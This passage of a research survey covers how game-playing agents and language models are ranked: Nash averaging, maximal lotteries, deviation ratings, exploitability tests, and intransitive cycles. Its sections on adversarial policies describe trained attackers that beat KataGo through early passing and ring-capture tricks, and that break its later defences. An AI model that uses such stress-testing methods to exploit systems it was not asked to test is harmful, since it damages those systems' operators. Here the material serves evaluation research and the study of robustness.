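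*Re-evaluating Open-Ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Liu, Gemp and colleagues, 2025) applies the approach to leaderboards where two chatbots answer the same prompt and a judge picks the better answer. It describes this as a three-player game in which one player chooses a prompt and the other two, the king and the rebel, each choose a model. The king earns up to 1 point if the judge prefers its model's answer and loses up to 1 point if the judge prefers the rebel's. The rebel's score is the reverse, except that it loses a full point for choosing the same model as the king. The prompt player scores highest when the judge's preference is strong, so it looks for prompts that separate the models.

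In a game like this, choosing the highest-entropy equilibrium no longer protects against copies. Take a player who can choose A or B, and add a copy of B. Entropy is highest when all three options get one third, which gives B two thirds in total. Liu and colleagues replace it with a measure they call affinity entropy, which compares the payoffs of every two options to see how similar they are. In this example, its simplest version is

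H = 1 − p_A² − (p_B1 + p_B2)²

Only the total weight on the two copies matters, and H is highest when A gets half and the copies share the other half.

Liu and colleagues tested this on 17 models and 500 prompts, with Gemini 1.5 Pro as the judge. They added copies of prompts on which Gemini 1.5 Pro did badly. Its Elo rank had fallen sharply after 250 extra prompts, but its equilibrium rank was still first after 500. The researchers warn that the judge may favour its own answers, so its first place means little, but this bias does not explain why only its Elo rank fell.

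Marris, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Deviation Ratings*, found a way to avoid choosing between equilibria. They rate a strategy by how much a player would gain or lose by switching to it:

r(s) = Σ σ(a) × [payoff of s against the others' strategies in a − payoff of a]

Here a is a combination of everyone's strategies, and σ(a) is its probability. The algorithm chooses σ to minimize the largest gain from switching strategies. It fixes the ratings of the strategies that reach this maximum, then repeats the process for the rest until every strategy has a rating. Several distributions may solve the problem, but they all give the same ratings. Adding a copy of a strategy only repeats a condition already in the problem, so it can't change the ratings. The method also corrects the flaw that exact ties cause in Nash averaging.

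Marris and colleagues (2025) applied deviation ratings to LiveBench, a set of 18 tasks for language models, using results from August 2024. Four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, tied for first place because each was best at something that separated the leading models. Elo ranked the four in an order that depended on how many tasks of each kind the benchmark happened to contain.

A simulation in the same paper gives some evidence that these ratings are useful as well as consistent. Marris and colleagues started with eight random strategies per player, rated them, and repeatedly replaced the lowest-rated quarter with new random ones. They then measured how far each population was from an equilibrium of the full game, which includes the strategies outside the population. Simple averages and deviation ratings both brought the population closer to equilibrium in a zero-sum game,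 but only deviation ratings did so in a game that was not zero-sum. The simulation covered only two small games, but it tested the ratings against something other than the pool's own results.

### Treating games as votes

Near-identical candidates can also change who wins an election. Lanctot and colleagues (2023) treat each game or task as a voter whose ballot lists the agents in the order they finished. An evaluator can then combine the ballots with any voting rule. Ballots record only the order, so scores in chips and bargaining points don't have to be converted to a common unit.

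Suppose that, among four agents, A beats B 60% of the time, B beats C 70%, and C beats A 80%. All three beat D, but A beats D far more often than B or C does.

| Win rate of ↓ against → | A | B | C | D | Average | Copeland score | Lottery weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 20% | 95% | 58% | 2 | 33% |
| B | 40% | – | 70% | 60% | 57% | 2 | 50% |
| C | 80% | 30% | – | 55% | 55% | 2 | 17% |
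| D | 5% | 40% | 45% | – | 30% | 0 | 0% |

A ranks first by average win rate because of its results against the weakest agent in the pool. The Copeland rule gives an agent one point for each opponent it beats more often than not and half a point for each opponent it has an even record against, so A, B and C tie under that rule.

Maximal lotteries are close relatives of Nash averaging. They use margins (the share of wins minus the share of losses) instead of log-odds, so 60% against 40% becomes 0.2. The rule then looks for weights that no agent beats on average. D loses to everyone and gets no weight. For the others to break even,

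- A: 0.2 p_B = 0.6 p_C
- B: 0.4 p_C = 0.2 p_A
- C: 0.6 p_A = 0.4 p_B

and the only solution is one third for A, half for B and one sixth for C.

It is safer to read these weights as showing that A, B and C form a top group. The weights don't measure each agent's strength, so B isn't necessarily the best. In a circle of three, each agent's weight is proportional to the margin between the other two. B has the most weight because C beats A so heavily, and B's weight would rise if C beat A even more often.

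The two rules treat copies differently. In the clone example, Copeland gives A 2 points, each copy of B 1.5 and C 1, so the copy still breaks the tie. Maximal lotteries are clone-proof, as are two older rules, ranked pairs and the Schulze method. Maximal lotteries also have two properties that no rule with a definite winner can combine. If one agent beats every other head to head, they always choose it, and if two sets of games each give the same winner, combining the sets gives that winner too. Lanctot and colleagues recommend maximal lotteries for these reasons. Evaluators can also run several rules side by side, as the organisers of the Concordia contest on cooperation did.

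The best evidence that voting rules predict results comes from Diplomacy, a seven-player game. Lanctot and colleagues took 31,049 online games between humans, used each method to rank the players from about 28,000 of them, and checked how well the rankings predicted the finishing order in the other 3,000. They repeated this with 50 random splits. Copeland made the fewest errors and did significantly better than Elo, although both use the same head-to-head comparisons. Borda, which gives points for each place on a ballot, did significantly worse than Elo.

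This supports Copeland more than it supports clone-proof ranking, because the comparison didn't include any clone-proof rules. A maximal lottery for the 52,958 players in the data would need a table with about 2.8 billion entries.

Supporters of equilibrium and of voting also disagree about which duplicates a ranking should ignore. Voting rules ignore duplicate candidates but count duplicate ballots, because two people with the same opinion deserve two votes. Lanctot and colleagues see this as an advantage, since an evaluator can give an important task more weight by repeating it. Liu and colleagues see it as a weakness on an open leaderboard, where anyone can submit the same kind of prompt hundreds of times. The right answer depends on whether repeated prompts reflect what users want or only who submitted them. *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) describes a compromise that keeps the Bradley-Terry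 model but gives each additional similar comparison less weight.

### The choice of equilibrium affects the ranking

Outside two-player zero-sum games, researchers need a reason to pick one equilibrium over another. Liu and colleagues start with every player choosing almost at random and gradually reduce the randomness until the players settle into an equilibrium. This tends to avoid equilibria in which a player would lose heavily if the others did something else. The equilibrium it found was the least risky by this standard of the 128 compared in their test.

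The ranking also depends on the type of equilibrium. In the same data, the coarse correlated equilibrium tied three models for first, while the Nash equilibrium separated them. An evaluator can't tell from the comparisons which ranking is right, because both use all of them. The evaluator has to decide whether it makes sense for the players' choices to be coordinated, and reasonable people could disagree about that.

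### Small errors can move the weights

Even in two-player zero-sum games, a small change in results can change the equilibrium abruptly. Suppose each pair of agents plays 40 games. A beats B by 33 to 7, B beats C by 33 to 7, and C beats A by 21 to 19. Because these results form a cycle, Nash averaging puts about 48% of the weight on each of A and C and 3% on B, and all three agents tie. If two of the games between A and C had gone the other way, A would have won 21 to 19, beaten both opponents and taken all the weight. B would then drop from a tie for first to last place because it won only 17.5% of its games against A, although the two games would barely change the agents' Elo ratings.

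Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge these jumps. They guarantee only that weights calculated from a slightly wrong table are still almost unbeatable under the true one. That is enough for someone choosing a mix of agents to use, but it doesn't help B's developer much, because the jumps can still happen.

Ma, Feuerriegel and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning*, add a penalty for concentrated weights, such as

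(λ/2) × Σ p_i²

With the penalty, there is only one equilibrium, and small changes in the table can cause only small changes in the weights. A larger λ makes the weights steadier. The researchers also correct the estimated table for bias from voters seeing only some of the agents.

They compared ten language models on 8,742 prompts, calculating separate weights for each prompt. An opponent choosing the best possible reply gained 0.380 on average against these weights, 0.395 against a bias-corrected Bradley-Terry model with separate ratings for each prompt, and 0.423 against a single maximal lottery for all prompts. Most of the improvement over the single lottery therefore came from treating prompts separately, and the rest came from allowing for cycles, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

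The penalty shifts the equilibrium towards agents that have copies, because two copies with a weight of 0.1 each add less to the sum of squares than one agent with a weight of 0.2. Balduzzi and colleagues had already noted that a smoother version of the Nash equilibrium loses its protection against copies.

Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, proved that robust lotteries keep that protection. Adding copies of a model, or versions that are no better against any opponent, leaves the weights on all other models unchanged. Robust lotteries maximise the worst result over a range of plausible sizes for the groups of users who vote, whereas a maximal lottery can change greatly when those sizes change slightly. In the paper's example, English speakers rank model 1 first, model 2 second and model 3 third. Spanish speakers agree except that they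 prefer model 3 to model 1, and all preferences are equally strong. If 51% of the votes come from English speakers, the maximal lottery puts all its weight on model 1. At 49%, it puts almost half on model 1 and almost half on model 3.

On votes from the chatbot leaderboard LMArena, grouped by language, the ordinary lottery chose only Gemini 2.5 Pro. A robust lottery spread its weight over four models. It had a higher win rate in the worst-served language group and slightly lower win rates in the best-served groups. On votes not used to compute the lotteries, the robust lottery's win rates fell by about 2 percentage points, compared with 6 for the ordinary lottery.

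Noisy results can also reward a developer for entering copies of a model, and equilibrium weights do not solve this problem. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that copies can help a developer even when the Bradley-Terry model is exactly right and there are no circles, because each copy plays its own games and gets another chance to be lucky. If two developers each enter one equally strong model, each has a 50% chance of finishing first. If one of them enters a second copy, that developer's chance rises to about 67%. The clone-proof methods protect against copies with identical results, but in a real tournament, copies' results differ by luck.

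Under their remedy, developers rank their own entries. If a developer ranks B1 above B2 but B2 gets the higher rating, both receive the lower of the two ratings. The developer's best score is then always B1's, so the developer gains nothing if B2 gets a lucky rating. Hays and colleagues proved that the most a developer can still gain from copies shrinks with the square root of the number of votes per pair.

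### One agent can take all the weight

If one agent beats every other, Nash averaging gives it all the weight, so the other agents' scores depend only on their results against it. Suppose A beats B 75% of the time and C 60% of the time, while B beats C 75% of the time. Nash averaging ranks C second and B last, because C loses to A less often. An ordinary average ranks B second, and B usually beats C. Ranking C above B makes sense if A is the opponent that everyone will face, but is misleading otherwise.

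It also wastes data. If each pair plays 40 games, B's place now depends on 40 games instead of 80. In a pool of 39 agents, it would depend on 40 of B's 1,520 games. A 30–10 score implies an Elo gap of 191 points, with a standard error of about 63 points. The single-rating view is clearly better here, particularly if circles are rare among real agents and games against the extra opponents provide useful information.

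Lanctot and colleagues (2023) reply by running maximal lotteries in rounds. They remove the winners of each round and solve the game again for the remaining agents, which recovers a full order where one exists and otherwise reports tied agents as a group. In the example, A wins the first round, and B beats C in the second. On AgentBench, a set of eight tasks for language models acting as agents, each of the first six rounds had a single winner, beginning with GPT-4, and the seventh produced a tie between two models.

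Marris and colleagues (2022) have a related problem because their rating is undefined for a strategy that the mediator never assigns. They suggest using an approximate equilibrium that gives every strategy some weight, giving the unrated strategies their worst possible payoff, or removing the dominant strategies and rating the others among themselves.

### An equilibrium covers only the agents entered

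Copies of an agent don't affect equilibrium weighting, but the weights can still depend heavily on which distinct agents take part. Lanctot and colleagues (2023) showed this by applying Nash averaging to the scores of eight agents on 54 Atari video games, treating the games as opponents that try to minimize the agents' scores. The equilibrium put all its weight on four games, and four agents tied for first place. When the researchers added human scores and a random player, the equilibrium again used four games, but only Breakout was in both sets. The human joined the tie and one of the original four agents dropped out. Under the voting rules, the order of the eight agents hardly changed, and the agent Rainbow came first under all nine rules.

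Part of the problem was how the method put the games' scores on a common scale. *Nash without Numbers* (2026) combines voting with equilibrium by replacing the scores with four grades for each game. With these grades, Rainbow comes out strongest even if an adversary chooses the games.

No choice of scale or weights can make up for a missing opponent. In a tournament with only Rock and Paper, Paper wins every game, so Nash averaging and both voting rules above rank it first. No entrant can beat the equilibrium weights, but a newcomer that plays Scissors would beat Paper every time. Balduzzi and colleagues accept this limit, writing that their method "is only as good as the data", and recommend it for pools with varied agents, but they give no way to tell whether a pool is varied enough.

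## The case for opponents from outside the pool

If no entrant attacks a weakness, no weighting of the pool's results can reveal it, as in the tournament with only Rock and Paper. Some researchers therefore want evaluators to add opponents that no developer entered, including opponents built to find weaknesses.

A pool can fail to reveal an agent's weakness even when its members play all three moves. Suppose ten agents play Rock-Paper-Scissors. Eight always play scissors, one always plays rock, and one picks at random. The rock player beats all eight scissors players and breaks even with the random player, so it tops the round robin. The Copeland rule also puts it first, and a maximal lottery doesn't distinguish it from the random player. But an outside agent that always plays paper would beat the rock player in every game and only break even with the random player.

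### Best response and exploitability

The best response to an agent is the strategy that does best against it. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, define it for two-player zero-sum games. Let v(π, σ) be the average payoff of agent π against opponent σ. The best response is the opponent that makes this payoff as small as possible:

b(π) = argmin_σ v(π, σ)

An optimal player can guarantee itself a certain average payoff against any opponent. This is the value of the game, v*. An agent's exploitability is how far it falls short of that value against its best response:

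exploitability(π) = v* − v(π, b(π))

If moving first matters, the evaluator averages over both seats. The two seats' values cancel because one is the negative of the other, leaving the average amount that the best responses win. The evaluator can measure this amount without knowing v*.

In Rock-Paper-Scissors, with 1 point for a win and −1 for a loss, v* is 0. Always playing rock has an exploitability of 1, because paper wins every time. An agent that plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each has an exploitability of 0.25, because paper wins half the games and loses a quarter. The random player's exploitability is 0, but it also averages 0 against every opponent, which is why it finished behind rock.

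An exact calculation has to cover every position in the game. Timbers and colleagues could do this in 30 microseconds for a very small poker game. The calculation is barely feasible for two-player limit Texas hold'em, which has about 10^14 decision points, and hopeless for the no-limit version (10^160) or Go (10^170).

### Training an opponent to find the weakness

For larger games, Timbers and colleagues train an opponent to approximate the best response to the agent under test. The agent is frozen, so it behaves like a fixed part of the environment, and they can use ordinary reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) to search for a strategy that beats it. The opponent also searches ahead, using the frozen agent's strategy to predict its replies. In games with hidden cards, the opponent doesn't see the agent's hand, so it estimates which hands are likely.

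In small games, where exploitability can be computed exactly, the method found 93% of a trained agent's exploitability in Leduc, a small poker game, and 97% in Liar's Dice. An almost perfect player won only 0.72 units per game from the same Leduc agent, about 30% of what a best response would win. A perfect player protects itself from losing but does not seek out the other player's mistakes, so testing an agent against even a very strong opponent can leave a large weakness hidden.

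The trained opponent follows the rules of the game, so on average it can't win more than the true best response. Its average winnings are therefore a lower bound on the agent's exploitability. If it wins a lot, the agent is exploitable, but if it wins little, either the agent is robust or the opponent's training failed.

Training failed in chess. The learner beat an early version of the researchers' own chess agent but none of the later ones, probably because it never won a game against them and so had nothing to learn from. Those later versions could be beaten, since the final agent could not beat Stockfish above level 5.

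*Beyond Reasoning* (2025) uses this kind of test on Solly, an agent for the bluffing game Liar's Poker. Trained opponents won about 1.0 units per round from a lightly trained version of Solly and about 0.25 from later versions. This is some evidence that Solly became more robust, but the opponents were small networks trained by a standard method, and they may have missed weaknesses that a better opponent would find.

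### A cheaper test in poker

*Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (Lisý and Bowling, 2016) used local best response, a method that needs no training. The tester needs the bot's strategy, meaning the probability that the bot takes each action with each possible hand. The tester starts by treating every hand the bot could hold as equally likely. After each of the bot's actions, the tester multiplies the probability of each hand by the probability that the bot would take that action with that hand, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

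The tester then picks its own action by looking one step ahead. It assumes that the bot may fold at once, and that otherwise nobody will bet again. If f is the chance of a fold, w the chance of winning if the bot stays in, P the pot, c the cost of calling and a the size of the raise, the raise is worth

f × P + (1 − f) × [w × (P + a) − (1 − w) × (c + a)]

Suppose the pot is 100 chips, there is nothing to call, and the tester has a 40% chance of winning. Checking is worth 40 chips. If a bet of 100 makes the bot fold half the time, and the tester wins 30% of the hands where the bot calls, the bet is worth 50 + 0.5 × (60 − 70) = 45 chips, so the tester bets.

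The top three bots in the 2016 Annual Computer Poker Competition finished within 24 thousandths of a big blind per hand of one another (the big blind is the larger of the two forced bets). Lisý and Bowling tested the second- and third-place bots and two older ones, and all four lost more than 3,000 thousandths per hand. They would have lost only 750 by folding every hand. The main cause was a shortcut common to the leading bots, which treat groups of similar hands as identical. Bots that share this shortcut are poorly equipped to exploit it in one another.

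The order also changed. Slumbot finished ahead of Act1 in the competition, but the tester, using the settings that worked best against each bot, won more from Slumbot (4,020) than from Act1 (3,302). This doesn't prove that Act1 is less exploitable, because both figures are lower bounds and Slumbot's may be closer to its true value.

The bounds also depend heavily on the tester's settings. When the tester could use 56 bet sizes from the start, it won 763 per hand from Slumbot. When it had to check or call in the first two rounds, it won 3,763, because it no longer bet too early. Against another bot, the tester lost 536 with a short list of bet sizes, although a true best response with the same list would have won 90. With the longer list, it won 2,403 from that bot.

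### Attacks on superhuman Go programs

The clearest example of a shared weakness comes from Go. KataGo is a freely available program that learned by playing against itself and plays far better than any human. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained attackers to beat it. The attacker could give KataGo's neural network any position and see the output, but could not inspect its internal values. It played against frozen copies of KataGo, starting with early, weak versions because an attacker that loses every game learns little. It learned only from its own moves, so that it would not just imitate KataGo.

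The first attacker tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. This trick is close to exploiting the tournament's rules. The attacker won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without look-ahead search, and its training used 0.13% as much computing power as KataGo's. The researchers then stopped KataGo from passing while the result could still change, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games.

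A new attacker, trained against the patched program with about 14% of KataGo's training compute, lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the original KataGo running 4,096 search steps per move, a setting at which KataGo plays well above the level of the best humans. With 10 million steps per move, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games. In the games it lost, KataGo's estimated chance of winning usually stayed above 99% until shortly before the capture, often until the move before.

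The attacker plays Go poorly and loses to human amateurs. But one of the researchers, a Go expert, learned its strategy from its game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without computer help. Other people used the same strategy to beat ELF OpenGo, FineArt, Leela Zero and Sai. A tournament among these programs could have run for years without revealing this weakness. The attacker itself won only 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, so testing a program with an attacker built for another can badly underestimate a weakness they share.

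Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. KataGo's developer had already begun training it on positions from the ring attack. The researchers also tried nine rounds in which an attacker and a defender took turns training against each other. Both defences worked against known attacks, but new attackers broke them:

| Defence | New attacker | Defender's search steps per move | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's compute as a share of defender's |
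|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on attack positions | A different trick, based on giving away two stones | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Attacker trained separately | 512 | 81% | under 5% |

The third defence replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, but ring attacks beat that too. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play training is the cause, because a program trained this way rarely faces an opponent that plays differently.

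After nine rounds, the defender lost only a few percent of its games to the attackers it had trained against. An evaluator who reused those attackers would have concluded that the weakness was gone. A fixed set of outside opponents becomes part of the pool once developers can train against it, so a fair test needs new attackers trained against the current version of the agent.

### Tests of language models

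Similar tests of language models are recent and mostly use small games. *Do Language Models Mix?* (Foster, 2026) gave six models a version of matching pennies. One player chooses Top or Bottom and the other chooses Left or Right. The first player wins by matching (Top with Left, or Bottom with Right), and the second wins by mismatching. Foster raised the first player's prize for Top and Left to eight times the base prize. At equilibrium, the first player should still choose Top half the time, because the second player could exploit any other mix.

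All six models chose Top between 95% and 99.7% of the time when they could reason before answering. Against them, an opponent that always plays Right would earn almost twice the base prize per game, compared with 1.5 times at equilibrium. Each model's earnings would fall from 1.875 times the base prize to between 1.0 and 1.05 times. Human subjects in an earlier experiment made the same mistake, choosing Top 96% of the time.

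Averages can hide this kind of weakness. When the two matching prizes were equal, the models chose Top about half the time overall, as they should, but only because Foster varied the order in which the prompt listed the actions. As the first player, Gemma 4 chose the first-listed action in all 1,440 trials, so an opponent who knew the order could have predicted every move. A random-number tool helped the models follow probabilities that Foster prescribed, but most remained exploitable in the game. The prompts did not tell the models to maximise their earnings, so some of the weakness may reflect disposition rather than capability.

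Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, trained agents against a fixed model, as in the Go attacks, but in mixed-motive games. Agents trained only to maximise their own reward learned to exploit GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI that was too willing to cooperate, but could not exploit a model trained to cooperate while punishing greed. Playing such games well takes more than resisting exploitation, so evaluators also use held-out co-players, meaning partners or opponents that neither the agent nor its developers have encountered before.

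### Fixed yardsticks

Playing against an outside program that stays the same for years can also show whether a whole pool has improved.

Perfect play is the best such reference point where a program can produce it. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) studied agents that play Hex, a game about connecting two sides of a board. The program MoHex plays it perfectly on boards up to 9 × 9. Jones set perfect play to an Elo rating of 0, so an agent's rating shows how far it is from perfect. An agent rated −50 should win about 43% of its games against a perfect player if they take turns going first. The gap between random and perfect play grew by about 500 points with each increase in board size, so the same rating is a smaller share of that gap on a larger board.

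Two of Game Arena's ten games also have known solutions. Plomecka and colleagues note that checkers is a draw with perfect play and that the first player can always win Four in a Row. An evaluator could let a model move first in Four in a Row against a perfect opponent and count how often it wins. Game Arena's ratings instead come from games between models.

In unsolved games, evaluators can use strong engines as opponents, as Game Arena did with Stockfish in chess. An agent that does well against them can still have weaknesses. Timbers and colleagues' Go agent won every game against two established programs, Pachi and GNU Go. The opponent they trained still learned to beat it reliably by exploiting how computer Go scores stones that human players would treat as captured.

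Many games have no strong engine, but general search programs can play almost any game whose rules have been coded. *A Unified Arena for LLM Agents across Diverse Eurogames* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 agents, each a language model combined with a particular harness, on ten eurogames. These are strategy board games, such as Splendor and Carcassonne, in which players build up long-term advantages. In 480 three-player matches, an agent's score was the share of opponents it finished ahead of, with half credit for ties. When agents play only each other, their average score on this measure is always 50%, however well they play.

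The researchers then tested three simple programs in 60 matches each, always against two of the language-model agents. The opponents, seats and starting positions were the same for all three. The random program picked any legal move. The heuristic program scored moves by fixed rules for each game and usually took the best one. The tree-search program tried up to 1,024 possible continuations before each move, using the heuristic's scores to guide the search.

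| Player | Average score | Lowest game | Highest game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best language-model agent | 75.6% | 54.2% | 87.5% |
| Tree search | 44.6% | 0% (Wingspan) | 83.3% (Brass: Birmingham) |
| Weakest language-model agent | 16.0% | 0% | 41.7% |
| Heuristic | 10.0% | 0% | 50.0% (Splendor) |
| Random | 0.8% | 0% | 8.3% (Brass: Birmingham) |

The random program's result shows that even weak agents in this pool play with some skill. Tree search did better than five of the twelve language-model agents and worse than seven, so the models look weaker in this comparison than on their own leaderboard. Zhang and colleagues call the comparison only approximate because the programs played in separate matches. Each program's score in a single game is based on six matches, so scores for individual games are rough.

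The tree-search results also show that an outside opponent can be a misleading standard if the evaluator uses only one game. With only the Wingspan results, all twelve agents would seem far ahead of simple tree search. With only the Azul results, where tree search scored 75%, it would seem ahead of most of the agents. The limit of 1,024 continuations is also arbitrary, and a larger search would probably set a higher standard.

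### Is the worst case worth finding?

The usual objection to searching for a best response is that the worst case may never occur in practice. Timbers and colleagues acknowledge the related problem that a strong chess player that loses to one clever line of play is as exploitable as a player that always resigns, because a best response beats both every time. Exploitability alone would therefore be a poor way to rank chess players.

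The search also takes a lot of computing. Timbers and colleagues used 68 specialised AI chips for a day, and the ring attack on KataGo took as much computing as a single graphics processor does in about 2,200 days. Playing against language models costs more. In Game Arena, a 100-hand poker session costs about $35.51. If both sides cost the same, the tested model's share of 10,000 practice sessions would be nearly $180,000, and learning to exploit the model could easily take more sessions than that.

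Supporters reply that the compute needed to find a weakness is a useful measurement. An attacker needs almost no training to exploit an agent that always resigns, but may need a great deal to find a rare losing line in chess. Tseng and colleagues count an agent as more robust if an attacker needs more compute to beat it. By this standard, KataGo's defences helped even though they didn't stop the attacks, because Wang and colleagues needed more compute for each gain in win rate against the version trained on attack positions. An evaluator could report how an attacker's win rate rises with training compute, and give every agent's attacker the same amount so that the comparison is fair.

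Methods that need fewer resources can also find some of the serious weaknesses. Local best response needs no training, and a few hundred short answers were enough to expose weaknesses in Foster's models. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, which searches for situations in which an agent fails, without training an opponent. Like the other methods, it can miss weaknesses, so finding none is weaker evidence than finding one.

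Whether the worst case matters depends on who the agent will face. An agent that negotiates or trades for money will meet opponents with a reason to look for weaknesses, and they can share what they find, as Go players did with the ring attack. Foster adds that when many people delegate decisions to the same model, an opponent who learns its habits in one deployment may be able to profit from them in others. The objection is much stronger when opponents have no reason to look for weaknesses. The ring attack matters little to someone who uses KataGo to analyse ordinary games between humans, so its average strength is the better guide for that purpose.

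## How often agents beat one another in a circle

The three views on ranking differ first over circular results, in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. If these circles are rare, a single rating loses little information, and weighting opponents by equilibrium mostly discards data. If they are common, a single rating hides results that matter. Luck can also produce circles, so counting them takes some care.

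### Circles that come from luck

Suppose three equally good agents play one game per pair. The three games can end in eight equally likely ways. In two of these, the results form a circle (A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, or the reverse), so the chance of a circle is one in four. Ten equally good agents form 120 groups of three, so about 30 circles should appear even if no agent has a style that troubles particular opponents.

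*Transitivity in Inhomogeneous Random Tournaments* (Chatterjee and Bhattacharya, 2026) also covers unequal agents. If A is better than B, B is better than C, and the better agent wins each match with probability p, a circle can arise in two ways. Either C upsets A and the other two matches go as expected, with probability p²(1 − p), or B upsets A and C upsets B while A beats C, with probability p(1 − p)². The total probability of a circle is therefore p(1 − p).

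Longer matches raise p. If the better agent wins 60% of single games, the chance of a circle falls as follows:

| Games per match | Better agent wins the match | Chance of a circle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 24% |
| 11 | 75% | 19% |
| 41 | 90% | 9% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |
| 201 | 99.8% | 0.2% |

If three agents are equally strong, the chance that they beat one another in a circle stays at 25% for any odd number of games per pair. Results among many closely matched agents will therefore almost always contain circles.

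An evaluator judging a particular circle should look at its closest match. If A always beats B, B always beats C, and A and C are even, a circle appears whenever C finishes ahead of A, which happens about half the time. The two lopsided results are not evidence that the circle is real. Over 40 games, C would finish ahead by 26–14 or more about 4% of the time by luck alone. That is fairly rare for one group of three, but 39 models form 9,139 such groups, so luck could still produce some circles with margins this large.

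Counting the circles in a full table is easy. In every group of three without a circle, exactly one agent beats both of the others. An agent that beats w opponents does so in w(w − 1)/2 groups. With n agents and no ties,

circles = n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 − Σ w(w − 1)/2

Kendall and Smith's coefficient of consistency, which Chatterjee and Bhattacharya study, is 1 minus the ratio of the number of circles to the largest number possible. A table with no circles scores 1. For ten agents, the largest possible number of circles is 40, and a table filled in by coin flips scores about 0.25 on average.

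### The spinning top

*Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) proposes that most games people enjoy are shaped like a spinning top, where height represents skill and width represents how many strategies at that level beat one another in circles. The shape is narrow at the top because the best strategies have few weaknesses to exploit, and narrow at the bottom because few strategies lose to everything. It is widest in the middle, where there are many styles, each good against some of the others.

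A mathematical proof shows that enormous circles exist. Two players can use their opening moves to signal who they are, and then one can lose on purpose according to a table fixed in advance. Go leaves room for at least 1,000 bits of signalling before the result is decided, which allows a circle of at least 2^1000 strategies. But nobody would enter a program that loses on purpose, so the proof is a poor guide to how often circles occur in real tournaments.

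"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" studied agents in nine games. For most of them, including Tic-Tac-Toe and Connect Four, it generated about 1,000 agents from standard search programs by varying the search depth and random seed, and added some that tried to lose. For StarCraft II, it used agents from the training of AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for that game. It then sorted the agents in each game into layers. The first layer contains every agent with some weight at the Nash equilibrium, and each later layer contains those with weight once the earlier layers are removed. In all nine games, the largest layers were in the middle.

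Some games designed for studying theory did not fit the pattern. In Blotto, where players secretly divide troops between battlefields, the layers kept growing with skill, because playing well means switching unpredictably among many arrangements of troops.

Part of the bulge may come from how the researchers made the agents. A program with a fixed random seed always plays the same way against the same opponent. When two programs search equally deeply but have different seeds, the result is repeatable but about as arbitrary as a coin flip. Roughly a quarter of groups of three such programs would form circles even if none of the programs had a distinctive style.

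### Evidence from human players

Sanjaya, Wang and Yang (2021), in *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess*, looked for the same shape in over a billion human games from two chess sites, sampling 120,000 a month from the larger one. They divided players into rating bands, treated each band as one player, and averaged the results between each pair of bands. Circles were most common at ratings between 1300 and 1700 in every year they examined. They suggest this may help explain why many players get stuck at that level.

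The method makes this weak evidence. Each band contains many people, so clashes of style between individuals largely average out. Neighbouring bands are nearly equal in strength, so luck can easily decide which comes out ahead. Where two bands had played no games against each other, the researchers used the result Elo predicts, and Elo predictions can never form a circle. These gaps are most likely at extreme ratings, where there are few players. The method could therefore produce a peak at the ratings where most players are, which is where the observed peak is. *JiangJun* (2023) reports a similar peak in more than 10,000 games of Xiangqi, or Chinese chess, but luck can affect the results even more in a data set this small.

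*On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2023) analysed individual players instead. Its chess data came from 4.7 million online games between strong players. Among pairs who had played each other more than 80 times, the main pattern in the results had no circles. StarCraft II looked less orderly, even among pairs with more than 200 games. The chess result agrees with the narrow tip of the spinning top, but it doesn't test the middle because the data included no average players. The analysis also kept only the largest pattern in the results, so it could have missed smaller circles.

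### Elo can fail without any circles

Bertrand and colleagues also show that a game without circles can still defeat Elo. Suppose A narrowly beats both B and C, while B crushes C:

| Wins of ↓ against → | A | B | C | Total (of 200) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 55 | 55 | 110 |
| B | 45 | – | 95 | 140 |
| C | 45 | 5 | – | 50 |

Head-to-head results rank A first, B second and C third. But when all pairs play equally often, Elo ranks agents by total wins. It puts B about 77 points above A and predicts that B wins 61% of their games, when B actually wins 45%. If A beats each opponent with probability g and B beats C with probability d, Elo wrongly ranks B above A whenever g is less than (1 + d)/3.

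Bertrand and colleagues fix this by giving each player two numbers, a strength u and a consistency v:

log-odds of i beating j = v_i × v_j × (u_i − u_j)

A consistent player reliably beats weaker opponents and loses to stronger ones. If every player's consistency v is positive, the player with the higher strength u is the favourite, so the model still ranks the players. Strengths of 2.94, 1.47 and 0 with consistencies of 0.07, 2 and 1 reproduce the table almost exactly. A is the strongest player but beats everyone only narrowly.

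When results don't fit Elo's scale, the ratings also depend on who plays whom. *Elo Ratings in the Presense of Intransitivity* (Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan, 2024) proves that in this case at least one change of schedule will change the final ratings, however many games the agents play. The proof considers schedules with just enough pairings to connect all the agents. In these schedules, only one chain of pairings links any two agents, and the gap between their ratings is the sum of the gaps along that chain.

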